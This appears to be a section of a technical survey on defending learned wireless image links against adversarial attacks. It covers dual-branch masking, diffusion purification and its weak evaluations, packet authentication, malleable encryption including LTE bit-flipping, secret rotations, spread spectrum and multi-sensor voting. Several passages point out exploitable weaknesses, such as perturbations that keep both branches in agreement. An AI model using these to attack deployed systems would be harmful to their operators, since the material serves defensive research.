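TwinViT-DeepJSCC, from October 2026, has defences at both ends of the link. The device encodes each image with two vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of small patches. Each encoder gets half the channel uses, so together they send no more symbols than a single encoder would.

A small network in each branch decides which features to keep. During training, the designer calculates how strongly an attack could act through feature $z_k$:

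$$\chi_k = \frac{\lVert\nabla_{z_k}L_{\text{adv}}\rVert_2}{\sum_j\lVert\nabla_{z_j}L_{\text{adv}}\rVert_2},$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss that the attacker wants to raise. A penalty then discourages the network from keeping features with a high $\chi_k$, and a second penalty holds the number of features it keeps near a target. In use, the device keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked features and needs no gradient or warning of an attack. It then scales the remaining features up to its usual power. If it drops half of them, each of the others gets on average twice the power.

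### Estimating how much to clean

The receiver corrects both branches for the channel, which gives two lists of features, $r_1$ and $r_2$. Training has aligned the branches position by position, so the receiver can measure their disagreement:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert r_1-r_2\rVert_2^2}{\lVert r_1\rVert_2^2+\lVert r_2\rVert_2^2}.$$

Noise, fading and ordinary differences between the encoders also make $\rho$ positive. The designers therefore measure its usual mean and spread on clean images at each SNR. A small network estimates the severity of the corruption, $\hat\kappa$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its inputs are the excess of $\rho$ over its usual value, the SNR, and how evenly another network weights the two branches when combining them. The designers train the estimator on pairs of clean and corrupted transmissions, for which they can calculate the true distortion.

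The receiver then cleans the combined features with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. It first adds noise up to a depth of

$$t = t_{\min}+(t_{\max}-t_{\min})\big(\lambda\hat\kappa+(1-\lambda)(1-\bar\gamma)\big),$$

rounded to a whole step, where $\bar\gamma$ is the SNR rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Severe corruption or a poor link leads to deeper cleaning.

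Fallahreyhani and colleagues tested the system on small photographs in 100 classes. Under a 20-step PGD attack on the image, the system improved accuracy by up to 38 percentage points over an undefended link and up to 13 over the best competing defence. Picture quality rose by up to 9.5 dB. Under Rayleigh fading, with an attack waveform calculated for the channel and sent at 10 dB less power than the signal, quality improved by up to 10.8 dB, making the mean squared error about 12 times smaller. These are the best cases over a range of SNRs. On very noisy links, the defended system under the optimised waveform could do slightly worse than an undefended one under random jamming, because noise hid the differences between branches that the estimator relies on.

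The ablation experiments removed or replaced one part at a time. Accuracy fell without the masking, with equal weights for the two branches, and with a fixed cleaning depth. No single part produced the whole gain. All of these experiments used PGD on the image, so they do not show which parts help against a radio attack.

The experiments do not test one weakness of the estimator. If an attack shifts $r_1$ and $r_2$ by the same amount, their difference is unchanged and $\rho$ hardly changes. An image perturbation reaches both encoders, so an attacker could search for one that harms the answer while keeping the branches in agreement. The receiver would then apply little cleaning on a good link. Fallahreyhani and colleagues leave attacks on individual defence modules to future work. They also do not describe how the attacker computes gradients through the masking and diffusion steps, so a fully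 adapted attack may reduce the measured gains.

The device runs two encoders and two masking networks, while the receiver runs the diffusion model. The paper gives a formula for the total computation but no measurements on a small device. *LiTCom* (2026), which does not study attacks, reports 3.1 billion floating-point operations for a DeepJSCC encoder used as a comparison. Two encoders of that size would need 6.2 billion operations before any masking, a considerable load for a battery-powered camera.

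### How far to trust purification

Diffusion purification can also be used alone as a defence. It adds noise to mask the perturbation, and a denoising network trained on clean data then reconstructs a plausible image. The noise must be strong enough to mask the attack without erasing the details that identify the object.

Ren, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of diffusion purification for learned links in *Asymmetric Diffusion Based Channel-Adaptive Secure Wireless Semantic Communications*. The device adds noise before encoding and the receiver removes it after decoding, with extra steps to remove channel noise. Under PGD attacks on small photographs, accuracy was 88.0% at an SNR of 6 dB or more, compared with at most 84.7% for an adversarially trained link. At −6 dB, the adversarially trained link did better, with 80.8% against 73.9%. Ren and colleagues model an attack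 on the channel as additional Gaussian noise, so their work provides little evidence about optimised waveforms. They also don't describe an image attack whose gradient passes through the purifier.

That omission matters because tests on ordinary image classifiers have repeatedly made purification look stronger than it is. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reviews later evaluations that found the gains were overestimated, including one that measured robust accuracy at 45.83%. *ADBM* (2024) also found the earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure, a widely used diffusion purifier, insufficient. In *Keep It Real* (2025), 100 iterations of PGD lowered the estimated worst-case accuracy of a purifier with nine diffusion steps to 14.1%. The attack took two days on two data-centre graphics processors, at about 16 images per processor per day. Few researchers will use that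 much computation to test a defence, so weak tests are likely.

Attackers often assume that the purifier leaves the image unchanged instead of computing its gradient. This shortcut makes the problem worse, because a purifier that withstands it may still fail against an attack that computes the gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the shortcut works against blurring and JPEG compression, which leave most of an image unchanged, but much less well against diffusion, which alters even clean images considerably. The paper also finds that purification rarely restores the original image and mostly smooths the perturbation or redirects its effect.

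Fallahreyhani and colleagues ran the best-adapted tests for split systems. In their study of an adaptive controller, they optimised their attacks through the whole defence and allowed for its randomness. Under the strongest radio attack, accuracy was 33% with adversarial training, which was higher than with no defence but lower than with fixed purification or the controller. The attacks used 20 gradient steps, and *Keep It Real* suggests that many more steps might lower the accuracy of the purified systems.

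Purification uses most of the energy in that study. Each step is assumed to use 1 millijoule and take 1.25 milliseconds, while the radio uses at most 1 millijoule per image. Fifteen steps raise the total from about 6 to 21 millijoules and the delay to 20.1 milliseconds, just over the study's limit of 20. Larger models are far slower. The diffusion model in *LiTCom*, which has about 2.6 billion parameters and restores received pictures, takes 1.2 seconds per step on a high-end graphics card.

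Purification does not protect against a false image that looks normal. If malware replaces the camera's picture with an earlier one of the empty room, the purifier has nothing to remove.

### Authentication and encryption on digital links

Cryptography can protect features in transit, but it does not make the networks more robust. Digital packets can carry keyed tags, which Chen, Jiang and Qin (2013) call message authentication codes in *Message Authentication Code over a Wiretap Channel*. These tags protect against both of the attacks that *Physical Layer Security* (2020) distinguishes: impersonation, in which the attacker sends a message while the real source is silent, and substitution, in which the attacker alters a real message. The message must also include a counter or the time to stop an attacker from replaying old features with their valid tag.

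Encryption alone gives no such protection. The fourth-generation mobile standard LTE encrypted user data without protecting its integrity, and *Breaking LTE on Layer Two* exploits the gap. LTE's cipher combines the message bits $m$ with secret bits $s$ to send $m\oplus s$, where $\oplus$ flips each bit of $m$ for which the bit of $s$ is 1. An attacker who flips chosen bits on the way, $\Delta$, delivers

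$$(m\oplus s\oplus\Delta)\oplus s = m\oplus\Delta.$$

The attacker never learns $m$ but controls exactly which bits change. In *IMP4GT Attacks*, Rupprecht, Kohls and colleagues used the missing protection to impersonate a user to a commercial LTE network, and the network to a user. They report the same weakness in early 5G. If a split system sent its features as ordinary floating-point numbers over such a link, an attacker who knew the packet format could reverse the sign of any feature by flipping one bit.

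### Keys on analogue links

Analogue links cannot use these tags, because noise changes every value. *Multi-hop Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with Deep Hash Distillation* (Bergström, Gündüz and Günlü, 2025) trains an image link together with a "deep hash", a network that gives pictures with similar content similar 64-bit fingerprints. A device could send the fingerprint as a protected summary, like the semantic signature of Alhaj and colleagues, but it would have the same weakness against an attacker who knows how the device computes it. Bergström and colleagues stress that the fingerprints are not cryptographic hashes, and they do not test an attacker.

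*Authentication over Noisy Channels* (2008) shows that, with a suitable code and a shared key, channel noise greatly reduces an opponent's chance of getting a forged message accepted. But this result applies to messages that the receiver decodes exactly, unlike the features sent over an analogue link.

Encryption is also difficult in a learned link. *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Semantic Communications* (2022) explains that a digital link can encrypt data between compression and error correction. Gündüz and colleagues note that digital encryption can make the transmitted bits completely independent of the source, but that it is unclear how to do this for continuous values. Independence would also conflict with how a learned link works, since it degrades gradually because its signal resembles the source.

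Tung and Gündüz (2022), in *Deep Joint Source-Channel and Encryption Coding*, found a partial way round this. Their device rounds each feature to one of 16 levels and encrypts it with a scheme based on a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. After decryption, the receiver has

$$z' = \bar z + e + n_c \pmod p,$$

where $\bar z$ is the rounded feature, $e$ a small error from the encryption, $n_c$ the channel noise and $p$ a fixed whole number. The noise is still simply added to the feature, so the networks can learn to tolerate it. On small photographs, the legitimate receiver got a picture quality of 25.95 dB. An eavesdropper with a trained decoder and a noiseless copy of the encrypted signal got 12.29 dB, slightly worse than guessing the average picture.

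The property that makes the scheme work also allows tampering, because if a man in the middle adds $s$ to the encrypted value, the receiver's feature also changes by $s$. Tung and Gündüz claim protection only against eavesdropping. Hiding the features prevents an attacker from tailoring a perturbation to them, but the attacker can use a universal perturbation without knowing them. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, Magmaw's waveform harmed an encrypted link.

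### Secret rotations and spread spectrum

A shared key can instead hide the directions in which the decoder is vulnerable. Suppose the device multiplies its features by a secret rotation $U$, which the two ends derive from their key and change for every transmission. The receiver reverses the rotation and gets

$$U^{\top}(Uz+a+n) = z+U^{\top}a+U^{\top}n.$$

A secret rotation leaves the statistics of Gaussian noise unchanged but points the attacker's waveform in a random direction. In the example with 40 symbols, the aligned attack with a power of 4 changed the class 99.9% of the time without the rotation. With the rotation, the attack has an average power of only $4/40 = 0.1$ along the direction that carries the class, the same as white jamming, and the error rate falls to about 1.3%. The rotation requires no extra channel uses or transmit power, but nobody seems to have tested it against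 attacks on a learned link.

The rotation must change with every transmission, because an attacker who knew the features of 40 suitably different transmissions could solve for a fixed $U$. Tung and Gündüz likewise consider scrambling and permutation too weak for modern secrecy. A fresh rotation still does not stop a man in the middle from multiplying the whole signal by $-1$, which gives the receiver $-z$ and reverses the class in the example. If the transmitter mixed known symbols with the features before the rotation, the receiver could detect the sign change and correct it.

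Spread spectrum is an older technique that also uses a secret pattern. In its direct-sequence form, the device spreads each symbol over $N$ channel uses by multiplying it by a secret sequence of $+1$s and $-1$s, scaled to keep the total energy the same. The receiver applies the sequence again and sums the results, which recovers the symbol at full energy with the usual amount of noise. An attacker who transmits energy $E$ over the same $N$ channel uses without knowing the sequence contributes only $E/N$ to the decoded symbol on average, a 20 dB reduction when $N = 100$. In frequency hopping, the device and receiver switch frequencies in a secret order, so the attacker has to guess the frequency or divide their power among several.

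Spreading works for analogue features as well as for bits, but it takes $N$ times as many channel uses, which conflicts with the purpose of a system that compresses an image to 20 numbers. In either case, an attacker with enough power can still jam the link.

### Why a secure link can carry a false picture

Every key-based defence protects data only after the device applies the key, so a picture that was already false by then passes all the receiver's checks.

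If the image chip itself signed each picture, malware in the camera's software could no longer alter it unnoticed. But the receiver in a split system gets features instead of the picture, so it cannot check the signature. Trusted hardware on the device would have to check it and then run the encoder too, or malware could swap in a different image after the check. The chip would also sign a picture of an adversarial patch or of a screen held in front of the lens, because its signature proves only what light reached it.

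### More than one sensor

To check the scene itself, a system needs a second view of it. With three cameras and a majority vote, an attacker has to fool two. If each camera fails independently with probability $p$, the vote fails with probability

$$3p^2-2p^3.$$

For $p = 0.2$ this is about 10%. For $p = 0.5$ it is still 50%, and above that the vote makes matters worse.

Camera placement matters more than the number of cameras. In the patch experiments by Yuan and Zhang, a patch succeeded 62.57% of the time from close in front and 0.19% from close at the side. A majority vote among one camera in front and two at the side would therefore be wrong in only about 0.2% of cases, if their errors were independent. But in the most oblique views from one to three metres, the patch succeeded 66.89% of the time. If the two side cameras were placed there, the vote would be wrong in 72% of cases by the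 same calculation, which is worse than the front camera alone. The photographs behind these rates show different objects, so the figures only illustrate the risk.

Different kinds of sensors share fewer weaknesses. A pattern that fools a colour camera may not affect a thermal camera or a door switch, although an intruder can also wear clothing designed to fool thermal cameras. A decoder trained on all the sensors' features at once may come to rely on a single sensor, which is what a dishonest partner in joint training tries to achieve. Making a separate decision for each sensor and then taking a vote avoids this, but uses more computation and transmits more features.

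Extra cameras add little protection on the radio side if they all report to one receiver, because a transmitter near that receiver can disturb every transmission. They also don't help against a backdoor in networks they all share if the trigger is visible to all of them or is in the channel.

### Coverage by attack point

In the table, "measured" means that an experiment on a split learned system tested the defence against that kind of attack. "Argued" means that the entry is based on reasoning or on evidence from other systems. "Untested" means that neither applies.

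| Defence | Sensing input | Receiver input | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on images | Measured: helps | Measured: limited help | Untested |
| Adversarial training inside a text transmitter | Measured at the embedding: helps or harms, depending on where training adds perturbations | Untested on the air | Untested |
| TwinViT-DeepJSCC | Measured: helps | Measured in simulation: helps | Untested |
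| Diffusion purification alone | Measured: helps, but stronger attacks may undo much of it | Measured in simulation: helps | Untested |
| Adaptive control of power, symbols and purification | Measured: helps | Measured in simulation: helps | Untested |
| Randomised smoothing at the receiver | Argued: helps if the encoder does not amplify changes | Argued: helps against small perturbations | Untested |
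| Detector for unusual features | Untested | Measured for a man in the middle: varies greatly with the network and split point | Untested |
| Authentication of digital packets | Argued: no help | Argued: exposes altered features but cannot stop jamming | Argued: protects finished networks in delivery, not against a dishonest supplier |
| Encryption alone | Argued: no help | Measured: does not stop the attack | Argued: no help |
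| Secret rotation or spread spectrum | Argued: no help | Argued: weakens an outsider's waveform | Argued: may disrupt waveform triggers, not noise triggers |
| Additional sensors | Argued: help if the attack misses enough of them | Argued: little help with a shared receiver | Argued: little help with shared networks |
| Training with triggers and correct labels | Untested | Untested | Measured: stops random waveform triggers |
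| Filtering features during joint training | Untested | Untested | Measured: helps against a dishonest device owner |
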